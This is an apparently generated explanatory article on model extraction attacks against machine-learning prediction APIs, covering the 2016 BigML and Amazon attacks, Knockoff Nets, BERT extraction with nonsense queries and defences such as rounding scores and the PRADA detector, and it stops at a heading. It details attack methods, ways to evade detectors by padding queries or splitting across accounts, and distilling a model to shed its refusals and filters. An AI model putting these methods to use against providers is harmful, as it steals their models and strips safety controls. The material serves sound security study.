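# Model extraction attacks on machine-learning APIs and the security controls used against them

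## What model extraction is and what an attacker can see through an API

Model extraction means reconstructing a machine-learning model's parameters or behaviour from its answers to queries, without access to its files. The parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and commercial owners usually keep them secret. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), credits Tramèr and colleagues with the first such attacks on online services. Those 2016 attacks worked on fairly simple models such as logistic regressions and decision trees. Ten years later the targets include the large language models behind chatbots, but the basic procedure is the same. The attacker sends inputs, records the outputs and uses them to reconstruct the model.

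Extraction is possible because companies tend to keep their models on their own servers and charge for the answers. They do this because models are expensive to make. The hardware for a single training run of a Google model with 340 million parameters, tiny by present standards, cost $61,000, according to *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019). Searching for a good design and good settings often costs more than the training itself.

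An application programming interface (API) is a fixed format in which one program makes requests to another. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of API on the platforms of cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers use a training API to build models from their own data. With a prediction API, a customer's program sends an input, such as a photograph or a question, and gets back the model's output, typically for a fee per query. The model file stays with the provider. The deployed model under attack is the target model, and the model that the attacker builds from its outputs is the copy. Papers also call the copy a surrogate, substitute or student.

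### What each kind of answer gives away

A classifier that sorts photographs into cats, dogs and foxes computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one. The probability of class i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all classes j. For one photograph, the logits might be 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1. The provider has to decide how much of this information to return, and Jagielski and colleagues distinguish five levels.

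| Kind of answer | What the customer receives |
|---|---|
| Hard label | cat |
| Label and score | cat 0.659 |
| Top-k scores (here k = 2) | cat 0.659, dog 0.242 |
| All scores | cat 0.659, dog 0.242, fox 0.099 |
| Logits | cat 2.0, dog 1.0, fox 0.1 |

A hard label shows only which side of a boundary the photograph is on. To learn how far away the boundary is, the attacker has to alter the photograph and query the API again, perhaps many times. A probability reveals much more because it usually shifts a little with every small change in the input, so two neighbouring queries are enough to show a slope. An attacker who has all the probabilities can also calculate the differences between logits. For example, the natural logarithm of 0.659/0.242 is 1.0, which is the gap between the logits for cat and dog. The probabilities don't reveal any offset common to all the logits, since logits of 5.0,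 4.0 and 3.1 would produce exactly the same probabilities. An API that returns logits reveals this offset as well.

More output generally helps the attacker, but how much depends on the method. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image model with 1,000 classes by training copies on its outputs. A copy trained on all 1,000 probabilities ranked the right class among its top five for 84.81% of test images. A copy trained on only the five highest probabilities did so for 85.00%, so the other 995 did not help that attack. Complete and precise scores are far more useful to an attacker who solves equations for the model's weights.

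A language model is also a kind of classifier. At each step it computes a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) describe the usual procedure for choosing a token in *Beyond Indistinguishability*. The software divides the logits by a setting called temperature, applies the softmax, discards all but the most likely tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities and uses them to draw one token at random. A customer who receives only free text sees only the drawn tokens. Each token is in effect a noisy hard label, because the draw does not always pick the most likely token.

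Some providers return more than text. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an option that also returns the log-probability of each token in the answer and of the most likely alternatives at each position, up to five at the time. A log-probability is the logarithm of a probability (−0.417 for the cat above). When the temperature is 1, the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. The number of probabilities returned now varies by model and service. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini return probabilities for the top 20 tokens and Microsoft's Azure service for the top five, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude return none.

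An attacker can still estimate probabilities that an API withholds, but this takes more queries. If the attacker sends the same prompt 1,000 times and about 250 of the answers start with a certain word, that word's probability under those settings is about 0.25, give or take a percentage point or two. The text alone is also enough for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, because a single answer can run to hundreds of tokens and contain a complete worked solution.

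### The query budget

Because of such costs, papers on extraction focus heavily on the query budget, the number of queries that an attacker can afford to send, or can send before the provider blocks them. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) points out that attacks on language models differ in how they choose their prompts, but all need many queries that each look plausible. A provider who inspects queries one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them, because any sign of an attack builds up over many queries.

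The obvious response is to cap queries. MITRE, a US non-profit, recommends caps per user, API key or device in its *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS, 2026), a public catalogue of attack techniques and countermeasures. In the same entry, MITRE warns that customers may spread requests over many accounts and that a cap may do little against an attack that needs few requests. Because an attacker may hold any number of accounts, a provider who counts queries per account can badly underestimate the attacker's query budget.

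### Three goals, and why accuracy is not fidelity

An attacker cannot recover the target's exact weights from queries alone if the target is a common type of neural network built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Jagielski and colleagues explain that many different sets of weights in such a network produce identical outputs. For example, doubling all the weights and the bias going into one unit and halving the weights coming out of it leaves every output of the network the same. Reordering the units within a layer also leaves the outputs unchanged.

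An attacker has three realistic goals, listed here from hardest to easiest. A functionally equivalent copy gives the same output as the target for every possible input. A high-fidelity copy gives the same label as the target on most inputs of a chosen kind, including those the target gets wrong. A copy with high task accuracy gives the correct label on most inputs, regardless of the target's answer. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) describes the target as the benchmark for fidelity and the ground truth as the benchmark for accuracy.

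A copy with higher accuracy can have much lower fidelity. Suppose a target spam filter sorts 1,000 emails into spam and not spam and gets 800 right, an accuracy of 80%. Copy A correctly sorts all 200 emails that the target got wrong, but only 650 of the 800 that it got right. Its accuracy is 85%, but it agrees with the target on only those 650 emails, so its fidelity is 65%. Copy B differs from the target on just ten emails, all of which the target got right, so its accuracy is 79% and its fidelity is 99%. A rival company that wants a good spam filter should prefer copy A, while a spammer who wants to test messages privately before sending them should prefer copy B.

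Published results seldom show such a gap, because two models that are both highly accurate must agree on most inputs. If the target is right on a share *a* of the inputs and the copy on a share *b*, both are right, and so agree, on at least *a* + *b* − 1 of them. The spam example has exactly this minimum, 0.80 + 0.85 − 1 = 0.65. In one experiment by Jagielski and colleagues on photographs of house numbers, the target was 97.36% accurate and a copy built from 250 queries was 95.82% accurate. The copy's fidelity could hardly have been below 93%, and it was 96.38%. High fidelity on an easy task is therefore weak evidence that the copy has reproduced anything specific to the target.

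A copy's fidelity, or how often it agrees with its target, can be lower on unusual inputs, so a fidelity figure means little without the kind of input it was measured on. Jagielski and colleagues gave a hypothetical attacker every advantage, including the target's training images and settings, and varied only the random choices made during training. The resulting copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images of clothing, 67.1% of adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes) and 60.2% of random noise inputs.

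Full functional equivalence can take more queries than any realistic budget allows. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some two-layer networks with 3k hidden units take on the order of pᵏ queries to extract, where p is the number of values that one input feature can have. For images with 256 brightness levels per pixel, such a network with only twelve hidden units takes about 4.3 billion queries. The networks in the proof are constructed worst cases that respond to only a tiny fraction of all inputs, which the attacker has to find by chance. An attack on a more ordinary network can succeed by assuming that it has no such small, hard-to-find regions.

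Vassilev and colleagues overstate the difficulty of functionally equivalent extraction when they call it NP-hard, a label for problems with no known efficient general solution. The theorem they draw on is about deciding whether two networks with known weights are equivalent, which is a different task.

### Stolen files and leaked training data

An intruder who breaks into a server and downloads the weights file has the exact model and doesn't need to build an imitation. MITRE lists this separately from model extraction, as "Exfiltration via Cyber Means". The intruder has to gain unauthorized access, whereas someone who extracts a model may be a paying customer with a valid key who uses the service much as others do. Encrypting the stored file can hinder the intruder but has no effect on extraction through the API.

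Recovering training data is a different attack from copying a model. Liu and colleagues define data extraction as getting a model to produce text that belongs to a protected set, such as private emails or copyrighted passages in its training material. This harms the people whose data it was, and the attacker may have no interest in the model itself. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a model's output can reveal about any single training record, does not guarantee protection against model extraction, as Vassilev and colleagues note, because it protects the data and not the model. The term "extraction" is used loosely, however. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, 2025) applies it to copying a model's behaviour, recovering its training data and stealing prompts, so a claim that a defence "stops extraction" needs to be checked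 to see which of these it covers.

### Why attackers do it

The most obvious motive for extraction is to save money. An attacker with a good copy no longer pays per query and avoids much of the expense of collecting data and developing a model. Jagielski and colleagues call this theft and distinguish it from reconnaissance, in which the attacker uses the copy to attack the target. Working on their own machine, the attacker can study the copy's internals and search for inputs that fool it without alerting the provider, then try those inputs on the target. The higher the copy's fidelity, the more of these inputs also fool the target. Vassilev and colleagues judge that extraction is often a step towards such attacks and not the end goal.

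A further motive, which matters more for language models, is to obtain a capability without its restrictions. Distillation is a cheap way to move skills from a large model to a small one, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The Forum considers distillation authorised within a single company or under a permissive open-source licence, and adversarial when done without the owner's permission. A hosted model is subject to terms of use, filters and account monitoring. A copy on the attacker's own hardware has none of these controls, and whoever trains it can leave out the examples in which the target refuses a request. Neither NIST nor MITRE mentions this motive in its entry on extraction, so the evidence for it has to come from what particular attackers have done.

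### The NIST and MITRE entries

Vassilev and colleagues give model extraction the code NISTAML.031 and file it under "Privacy Compromises". They explain in a footnote that the privacy is the model owner's, since the attacker learns confidential information about the model. The entry appears only in the half of the taxonomy that covers predictive AI, such as classifiers. The index for generative AI has entries for data extraction and prompt extraction but not for model extraction.

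In the July 2026 version of ATLAS, MITRE lists "Extract AI Model" as technique AML.T0024.002 and applies it to predictive, generative and agentic systems. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, matches MITRE's entry and NIST's to a single category of attack, but NIST's entry covers more methods. MITRE describes one method, in which the attacker records the target's answers and trains a separate model on them. NIST also includes the algebraic recovery of weights and attacks that reconstruct a model from the hardware's electromagnetic emissions without using an API.

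MITRE also grades each technique by the evidence for its use. The lowest grade, "Feasible", means a technique has worked in a research or academic setting, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). In ATLAS, two techniques for inferring training data through an API are graded "Feasible", and Extract AI Model has the highest grade, "Realized".

Several of the countermeasures in ATLAS are ordinary security measures, such as identity checks for API users, limits on which staff can reach a production model, and encryption of model files. General security standards have long included similar measures under three common headings, which are access control, data protection and asset management. Access control means deciding who may use a system and what each user may do. Data protection means keeping information confidential and intact wherever it is stored, sent or used. Asset management means keeping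 a current record of an organisation's hardware, software, data and services, including who is responsible for each and how important it is.

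## The 2016 attacks on BigML and Amazon Machine Learning

A company that sells predictions relies on its customers being unable to work out the model from the answers. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, extracted models from two commercial services, BigML and Amazon Machine Learning. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, trace the idea to Lowd and Meek, who in 2005 recovered the weights of simple two-class models from hard labels. Tramèr and colleagues had more information, because Amazon, BigML, Google and Microsoft all returned precise confidence scores along with the labels.

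The team used its own accounts to train the target models on public data and queried them as a customer would, without bypassing any login or access control. It informed the affected services in February 2016 and presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium that August.

### Solving equations for the weights

Amazon's service built logistic regression models. A two-class model of this kind multiplies each of the d input features by a weight and adds up the results, plus a constant b, the bias. In vector notation the sum is w·x + b. The model then turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

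p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

An attacker can undo this last step. Dividing p by 1 − p gives e raised to the power w·x + b, so taking the natural logarithm leaves

ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker can compute the left side, called the log-odds, from the API's answer. They also chose x, so the only unknowns are the d weights and the bias. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries are enough to find them all, provided that no equation follows from the others.

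For example, a model might have two features, weights w = (2, −1) and bias b = 0.5. An attacker who does not know the weights or bias sends three queries.

| Query | Right side of the equation | Answer | Log-odds | Answer rounded to two decimals | Log-odds after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | b | 0.6225 | 0.500 | 0.62 | 0.490 |
| (1, 0) | w₁ + b | 0.9241 | 2.500 | 0.92 | 2.442 |
| (0, 1) | w₂ + b | 0.3775 | −0.500 | 0.38 | −0.490 |

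The first query gives b = 0.5. Subtracting b from the other two results gives w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 and w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1, so the three queries recover the whole model.

With rounded answers, the same subtraction gives b = 0.490, w₁ = 1.953 and w₂ = −0.979, each 2% to 2.5% too small in magnitude. Because all three shrink by nearly the same proportion, the boundary between the two classes hardly moves. If both features range from −1 to 1, the copy and the target give different labels for only about 4 inputs in 10,000.

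Rounding distorts the log-odds more when the probability is close to 0 or 1. An error of 0.005 shifts the log-odds by about 0.02 at a probability of 0.5, but by 0.4 or more at 0.99. Any probability above 0.995 rounds to 1.00, which has infinite log-odds and makes the equation useless. An attacker can get around this by choosing inputs that give probabilities closer to 0.5, or by sending extra queries so that the rounding errors partly average out.

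Tramèr and colleagues first ran the attack on their own machines, against models trained on six two-class data sets. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the target on every input tested, and their probabilities differed from the target's by less than one part in a billion. The number of queries depends on the number of features, not the amount of training data. A customer could therefore have a provider train a model on millions of records, extract it with a few dozen predictions and never pay for another prediction. That would hurt a provider that charges little for training and hopes to recover the cost from prediction fees.

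Models with more than two classes have a set of weights for each class. Tramèr and colleagues fitted these numerically, adjusting the copy until its probabilities matched the recorded answers, and used one query per unknown. A softmax model can be copied with fewer queries. The differences between its logits can be calculated from the probabilities and are again linear functions of x, so d + 1 sufficiently precise answers are enough to reproduce its output. Researchers applied closely related algebra to large language models in 2024.

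The numerical method also worked on small neural networks, although the fitting can settle on a wrong solution. For a network with 20 hidden units and 2,225 unknown parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on 98.17% of test inputs, and 11,125 queries raised agreement to 99.96%.

### Finding the paths through a decision tree

BigML's main product was the decision tree, which tests an input on one feature at a time ("is the income above 30,000?") until it reaches an end point, or leaf. Each leaf holds a label and a confidence score. The score is constant within a leaf and jumps at its edges, so an attacker has no smooth formula to invert.

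Tramèr and colleagues used the confidence score to identify leaves in BigML's decision trees. BigML calculated the score from the training records that reached each leaf and reported it to five decimal places, which gave many leaves a unique combination of label and score. Two queries that returned the same combination had probably reached the same leaf.

The paper's example is a tree with two features, a size between 0 and 100 and a colour. The attacker first queries a red item of size 50 and notes the answer. Changing the size to 0 and then to 100 produces two different answers, so the tree must test size on the path to this leaf. The attacker then searches by repeated halving and finds thresholds at 40 and 60. Locating one such threshold to the nearest 0.001 takes about 17 queries. Next, the attacker keeps the size at 50 and tries the other colours, all of which change the answer. This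 leaf therefore covers only red items with a size above 40 and at most 60. Each new answer reveals another leaf, where the attacker repeats the procedure until no new leaves turn up.

The method fails where neighbouring leaves share a label and a score, because the attacker can't tell them apart. One public BigML tree, which predicted how people like their steak cooked, had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct combinations of label and score. The copy agreed with the original tree on 92.45% of test inputs.

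BigML's API largely solved this problem for the attacker by letting customers leave features blank. When a query reached a test on a blank feature, BigML stopped there and returned the prediction and score for that point in the tree. A completely blank query therefore stopped at the first test. The attacker could then fill in one feature at a time, and only the feature being tested would change the answer. BigML's response also listed the features involved. The attacker could repeat this to work down the tree layer by layer. For the steak tree, this took 4,013 queries and produced a copy that agreed with the original on every input tested. For a tree of 318 leaves built from US tax records, it cut the number of queries from 101,057 to 29,609.

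### Results on the live services

The main results come from four attacks on models running on the two companies' own servers. In each attack, the copy matched the target on 100% of the inputs tested.

| Service | Model | Training data | Queries | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Digits (images of handwritten numerals) | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult (census records) | 1,485 | 149 |
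| BigML | Decision tree | German Credit (loan risk) | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML | Decision tree | Steak Survey | 4,013 | 2,088 |

Waiting for responses took up most of the extraction time, at about a tenth of a second per query on Amazon and half a second on BigML. Amazon charged $0.0001 per prediction, so extracting the two models hosted there cost 7 and 15 cents. On BigML, the model's owner set the price, and anyone who expected to make more than 1,150 predictions with the credit model would have saved money by extracting it first.

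The census model took more queries than its number of features suggested because Amazon processed the inputs before applying the weights. By default, it divided each numeric feature into ranges and gave each range its own weight. The attackers first had to find the edges of these ranges by looking for jumps in the score. They could also leave features blank, which Amazon treated as zero, so a query with only one feature filled in isolated one unknown weight.

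The conditions favoured the attackers, because the services' documentation supplied most of what they needed to know about the type of model and its inputs. They guessed the rest and checked whether the resulting copy worked. The experiments showed that the method worked on production systems, but they are not evidence that anyone had stolen a paying customer's model.

An extracted model can also reveal information about the people in its training data. An earlier attack had reconstructed recognisable faces from a face-recognition model using about 20,600 queries per person, or about 800,000 for all 40 people in the data. Tramèr and colleagues extracted an approximate copy of the model with 41,216 queries and then reconstructed all 40 faces on their own computer.

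### Rounding the scores, or withholding them

The obvious remedy is to return less information. Amazon reported scores to 16 significant digits and BigML to five decimal places. Tramèr and colleagues repeated their attacks with less precise scores, and the effect on the attacks depended heavily on the type of model.

Rounding to four or five decimals made no difference to the attack on multiclass logistic regression. Rounding to two or three decimals weakened the attack, but it still did far better than one using labels alone. This fits the small example above, where two decimals were enough to place the boundary almost exactly.

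Rounding protected decision trees more, because it can give different leaves the same scores. For most of the classification trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely undermined the attack. The attack kept working on two of them, including the tax tree, until the scores were rounded to two decimals. Rounding did not protect trees that predict a number, such as a price, because the prediction itself identified the leaf.

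If the API returns only labels, the equation solving described above no longer works, because a label doesn't reveal the log-odds. But the attacker can still search for the decision boundary, where w·x + b = 0, and each point on it gives a linear equation. In the two-feature example, the label changes between (0, 0) and (−1, 0), and repeatedly halving that interval locates the change at (−0.25, 0). So −0.25w₁ + b = 0, which gives w₁ = 4b. A second search finds the boundary at (0, 0.5), so w₂ = −2b. The ratio w₁ : w₂ : b is therefore 4 : −2 : 1, the same as in the target. The attacker can reproduce all the target's labels but not its confidence scores. Finding each boundary point to the nearest 0.001 takes about ten queries, whereas a score gives an equation with one.

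This is essentially Lowd and Meek's method, and it works only for two-class linear models. For other models, Tramèr and colleagues trained a copy on the labels the target returned. The last column below shows the cost of the average number of queries at Amazon's 2016 rate, although Amazon's service did not offer neural networks.

| Target | Average queries with scores | Average queries with labels only | Cost with labels only |
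|---|---|---|---|
| Two-class logistic regression | 41 | 2,050 | $0.21 |
| Multiclass logistic regression | 260 | 26,000 | $2.60 |
| Small neural network | 5,410 | 108,200 | $10.82 |

Withholding confidence scores made logistic regression models 50 to 100 times more expensive to extract, but the attack still cost at most a few dollars. The neural networks were somewhat harder to extract. Even with 20 times as many queries, the copies agreed with their targets on 99.16% of test inputs, compared with more than 99.9% when scores were available, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that an attacker would save any money.

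Tramèr and colleagues did not try to extract decision trees from labels alone. For lopsided trees with yes-or-no features, the best label-only method they knew of could in theory take exponentially more queries than one that uses the scores to tell the leaves apart. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018), Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues extracted trees from labels about as efficiently as the 2016 attack. They also extracted most two-class linear models with about 9 cents' worth of Amazon queries. When the target gave wrong labels at random with a small fixed probability, the cost rose to $3.65.

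### BigML's reply

BigML disputed the importance of the findings in a blog post, *Hype or Reality?* (atakancetinsoy, 2016). It pointed out that no BigML user was charging for predictions and that the researchers had put up the only black-box models on offer. Owners could already download their own models and use them for free. These are fair points about the harm done in 2016, and they agree with what the experiments tested. BigML's response was less convincing on defence. The company described the exact attack as useful only against single trees, recommended more complex models such as random forests (large groups of trees that vote), and said it could easily detect and slow down the systematic searching needed to copy them. It offered no test of such a detector. A detector also would not help much with logistic regression, because a few dozen random inputs in a single batch are enough to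 copy the model.

Random forests are harder to extract, but explanations returned by an API can make even an exact copy possible. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, attack services that explain a decision by returning the closest input that would have received a different one. For a refused loan, this might be the same application with just enough extra income to be approved. Each returned input lies on an edge between two regions of the model. The attacker splits the input space at that edge and queries the middle of each part, repeating this until every input within a part gets the same answer. The result is functionally equivalent to the target, whether that is a single tree or a forest. The method assumes that the API always finds the closest such input and lets the customer confine the search to a chosen region.

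### What prediction services return today

Ten years later, detailed scores are still widely available. BigML added probabilities to its existing confidence scores in January 2018. According to BigML's current documentation, each individual prediction comes with a confidence, a probability or an expected error. Batch predictions leave these out unless the customer asks for them. A query that leaves a feature blank can still return the prediction and confidence of an intermediate point in the tree, the behaviour that the layer-by-layer attack exploited.

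Amazon's cloud division, AWS, no longer accepts new users for Amazon Machine Learning, according to its *What is Amazon Machine Learning*, and directs customers to a newer service called SageMaker AI. A SageMaker model's output depends on how the owner built it. The linear learner, the closest equivalent to the models attacked in 2016, returns a label and a score, or one score per class if there are several, as shown in AWS's *Linear learner response formats*. Autopilot, which chooses and trains a model automatically, returns only the label by default. The owner can switch on the probabilities for all classes, as AWS's *Configure inference output in generated containers* explains. One customer who did so posted the output on AWS re:Post, the company's question-and-answer forum. The probability, 0.8901974558830261, has the same 16 digits of precision that Amazon offered in 2016.

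## Copying classifiers by training on their answers, and the defences tested against it

Equation solving works on models with a simple formula but fails on large neural networks. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) reports that the 2016 approach did no better than guessing on modern image classifiers. An attacker can instead imitate such a network by using it as a cheap labelling service, sending it thousands of inputs and training a new network on the answers. The copy's weights will differ from the target's, but that hardly matters to an attacker who only wants a working classifier.

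### The attack loop

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, describe a general procedure that covers the earlier attacks as well as their own:

1. Choose a first batch of inputs, such as ten photographs of each kind of traffic sign.
2. Send them to the API and store each one with the target's answer.
3. Pick a network design and train a copy on the stored pairs.
4. Use the copy to work out which inputs to send next, and go back to the second step until the query budget runs out.

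Attacks differ most in how they choose the next inputs. In an early method that Juuti and colleagues used as a baseline, Papernot and colleagues shifted each stored image a little in the direction that makes the copy doubt the target's label:

x′ = x + λ · sign(∇ₓL)

L is the copy's error in predicting the label the target gave x, and ∇ₓL lists how fast that error grows as each pixel gets brighter. The formula uses only the signs of these values, so every pixel gets brighter or darker by the same step λ, which was a tenth of the brightness range in the tests. The shifted image tends to lie closer to one of the copy's boundaries between classes, and the target's answer helps show whether that boundary is in the right place. Each round doubles the number of stored images, so 100 handwritten digits become 102,400 after ten rounds. With about that many queries, the copy agreed with its target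 on 95.1% of test images. Juuti and colleagues raised this to 97.9% by taking larger steps in several directions.

### Knockoff Nets

Juuti and colleagues assumed an attacker with few natural images who trains the copy from scratch. Orekondy and colleagues gave their attacker a very large set of unrelated photographs and a network already trained to recognise everyday objects. This attacker didn't know the target's design, its training images or even what its classes meant, and received only a list of probabilities for each photograph.

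In the simplest version, the loop runs only once. The attacker draws 60,000 photographs at random from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, and trains a copy on the target's answers. An adaptive version learns which categories to draw from. It rewards photographs that the target classifies with high confidence, that bring in neglected classes or that the copy gets wrong, and it favours categories whose photographs have recently earned more than the average reward. Orekondy and colleagues tested both versions on four targets.

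| Target's task | Classes also in ImageNet | Target's accuracy | Copy, random photographs | Copy, adaptive choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 42% | 78.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| 200 bird species | 1% | 76.5% | 68.0% | 69.7% |
| 67 indoor scenes | 15% | 74.9% | 66.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 0% | 58.1% | 47.7% | 44.6% |

The bird result is the most surprising, because the copy was trained without photographs of most of the species it learned to identify. Presumably the probabilities that the target assigns to an unrelated photograph still depend on the shapes and colours it uses to distinguish birds. The copy of the eye-disease model also did far better than guessing, which would give 20% accuracy.

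Choosing photographs adaptively helped most when the pool included the target's own training images. The copy of the bird classifier then reached 68.3% with 10,000 queries, compared with 60,000 when photographs were chosen at random. With unrelated photographs, the more realistic case, the gain was small.

Withholding probabilities hurt this attack more than rounding them did. For the 256-object target, a copy trained on hard labels kept 76% to 84% of the accuracy it had with all the probabilities. Returning the top two probabilities raised this to 91%, and returning the top five raised it to 96%. Rounding all the probabilities to two decimals left it at 99%.

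Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that identifies facial characteristics in photographs. For $30 in query fees, they produced copies that performed 76% to 82% as well as the service. Image services at the time charged $1 to $2 per 1,000 queries, so $30 would have bought 15,000 to 30,000 answers. The $30 excludes the attacker's computing and labour costs. The test labels were the service's own answers, which the team screened by hand, so the result mostly measures agreement with the service and is weaker evidence that the copies identified facial characteristics correctly.

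All four test targets and their copies started from networks trained on ImageNet, which also supplied the query photographs. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) examined how much the attack depends on such assumptions. According to the survey *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), it found that the copy could have a different design from the target, but the attack performed well only if both started from pretrained networks.

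### Copying a language classifier with nonsense

Pretraining mattered even more for text. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, attacked models built on BERT, a language model Google had released publicly. Developers turned BERT into a classifier by adding a small output layer and further training the model on their own examples. An attacker can also download BERT, and so needs the target's answers only for this further training.

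The attacker in this study had no examples of the task. One set of queries was words drawn at random from a Wikipedia vocabulary, and another was real Wikipedia text. For tasks with two inputs, the team added a simple rule. To get a question about a paragraph, for instance, they picked words from the paragraph, put a word like "what" in front and added a question mark. One result was "How workforce. Stop who new of Jordan et Wood, displayed the?"

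The costs below are estimates based on Google's prices at the time. The scores for finding an answer in a paragraph are F1 scores, which give partial credit for overlapping words. The other scores are accuracies.

| Task | Queries | Estimated cost | Target | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a sentence positive or negative? | 67,349 | $62 | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 |
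| Does one sentence follow from another? | 392,702 | $388 | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 |
| Find the answer in a paragraph | 87,599 | $115 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 |
| Answer yes or no from a paragraph | 9,427 | $5 | 76.1 | failed | 66.8 |
| The same, with 50 times the queries | 471,350 | $516 | 76.1 | not reported | 72.7 |

A tenth of the queries, worth about $6, still produced a copy of the sentiment model that was 89.6% accurate. The yes-or-no model was much harder to copy. Always giving the more common answer would score 62.1%, so the $5 copy had learned very little.

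Returning only hard labels, without probabilities, lowered the copies' scores by just 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points here, far less than in the test with 256 kinds of object. One likely reason is that a classifier with two or three classes has few probabilities to hide.

The copies had learned the task but did not always answer as the target did. Krishna and colleagues tested the question-answering copies on new nonsense queries of the kind used to train them. The copies' answers matched the target's with F1 scores of only 50.5 for random words and 59.2 for Wikipedia text.

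To find out why nonsense works, the team trained five versions of the question-answering target that differed only in their random starting points. The five mostly agreed on real questions but often disagreed on nonsense. The nonsense questions they agreed on made much better training material. People could not see what these questions had in common. Three volunteers gave the same answer to them only 22% to 23% of the time, but answered 77% of real questions correctly.

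A copy that didn't start from a pretrained language model did badly, scoring 79.5 when trained on the target's answers to real questions and at most 58.9 when trained on its answers to nonsense questions. A copy that started from XLNet, a stronger public model than BERT, scored 89.2, three points more than a BERT copy trained on the same answers. Better public models therefore make this kind of extraction easier, even if the target stays the same.

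### Looking for patterns in the queries

Juuti and colleagues' main proposal was an extraction detector, also called PRADA. It examines the distances between a client's queries rather than whether any single query looks malicious. For images, it uses Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding pixels.

For each new query, PRADA finds the closest stored query that the target gave the same label and records the distance between them. Once it has 100 distances, it discards extreme values and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W, which is close to 1 when the distances follow a bell curve. If W falls below a chosen threshold, PRADA raises an alarm.

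Distances between random points in a bounded space nearly follow a bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected distances between ordinary customers' queries to do the same. Generated queries break the pattern because the attacker controls their spacing. If an attacker changes each of an image's 784 pixels by 0.1, the new image is exactly 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from the original, provided no pixel hits the limit of its range. Thousands of such queries produce a spike at that distance.

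The table shows how many queries each attack sent before the alarm. "Several directions" is the team's own improved attack.

| Target and threshold | False alarms | 2016 attack on neural networks | Papernot's attack | Several directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 |
| Traffic signs, 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed |
| Traffic signs, 0.94 | 0.1% | 5,020 | 430 | 440 |

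PRADA therefore caught both earlier attacks without a false alarm but missed a new one until the team raised the threshold. The higher threshold also caused false alarms for honest users. The 0.1% is the share of 50-query blocks that set off an alarm. If alarms were spread evenly, about one honest customer in nine would trigger at least one over 6,000 queries. The figure excludes one of the simulations, in which a car photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches. Those images are close together, and the higher threshold produced many false alarms on them.

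An attacker who knows how the detector works can evade it by adding useless queries that fill out the bell curve. Juuti and colleagues calculated that this would take three to ten times as many queries as the attack itself. The figure is a lower bound, because they worked with ideal distances and did not find an easy way to make images that produce them. Splitting the attack among accounts is simpler, because PRADA does not test a client until it has more than 100 distances from that client. An attacker with 600 accounts could send 60,000 queries without being tested.

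All the attacks in these tests generated at least some of their queries. The Knockoff Nets attacker sends ordinary photographs, which have no artificial spacing to detect, so PRADA's results are weak evidence of how well it would work against that attack.

Nonsense text is easier to spot one query at a time. Krishna and colleagues trained a filter to tell real inputs from nonsense using the target model's internal activity, so that the API could give random answers to anything suspicious. On a test set that was half real and half nonsense, the filter was 99.3% accurate for sentence pairs and 98.8% for questions. If it misclassified real and nonsense inputs equally often, about 7 in every 1,000 real sentence pairs would get a random answer. Its accuracy fell to 87.4% on sentence pairs made by shuffling the words of real examples. An attacker who can collect real text avoids the filter, and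 Krishna and colleagues expected that nonsense designed to fool it would also succeed.

Another defence used a question-answering model that could reply that a question had no answer. The model gave this reply to 97.2% of the random-word questions and 78.6% of those based on Wikipedia text. The best copy scored 64.3, compared with the target's 80.4. But an attacker can see these replies and discard most of them before training.

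### Poisoning the probabilities

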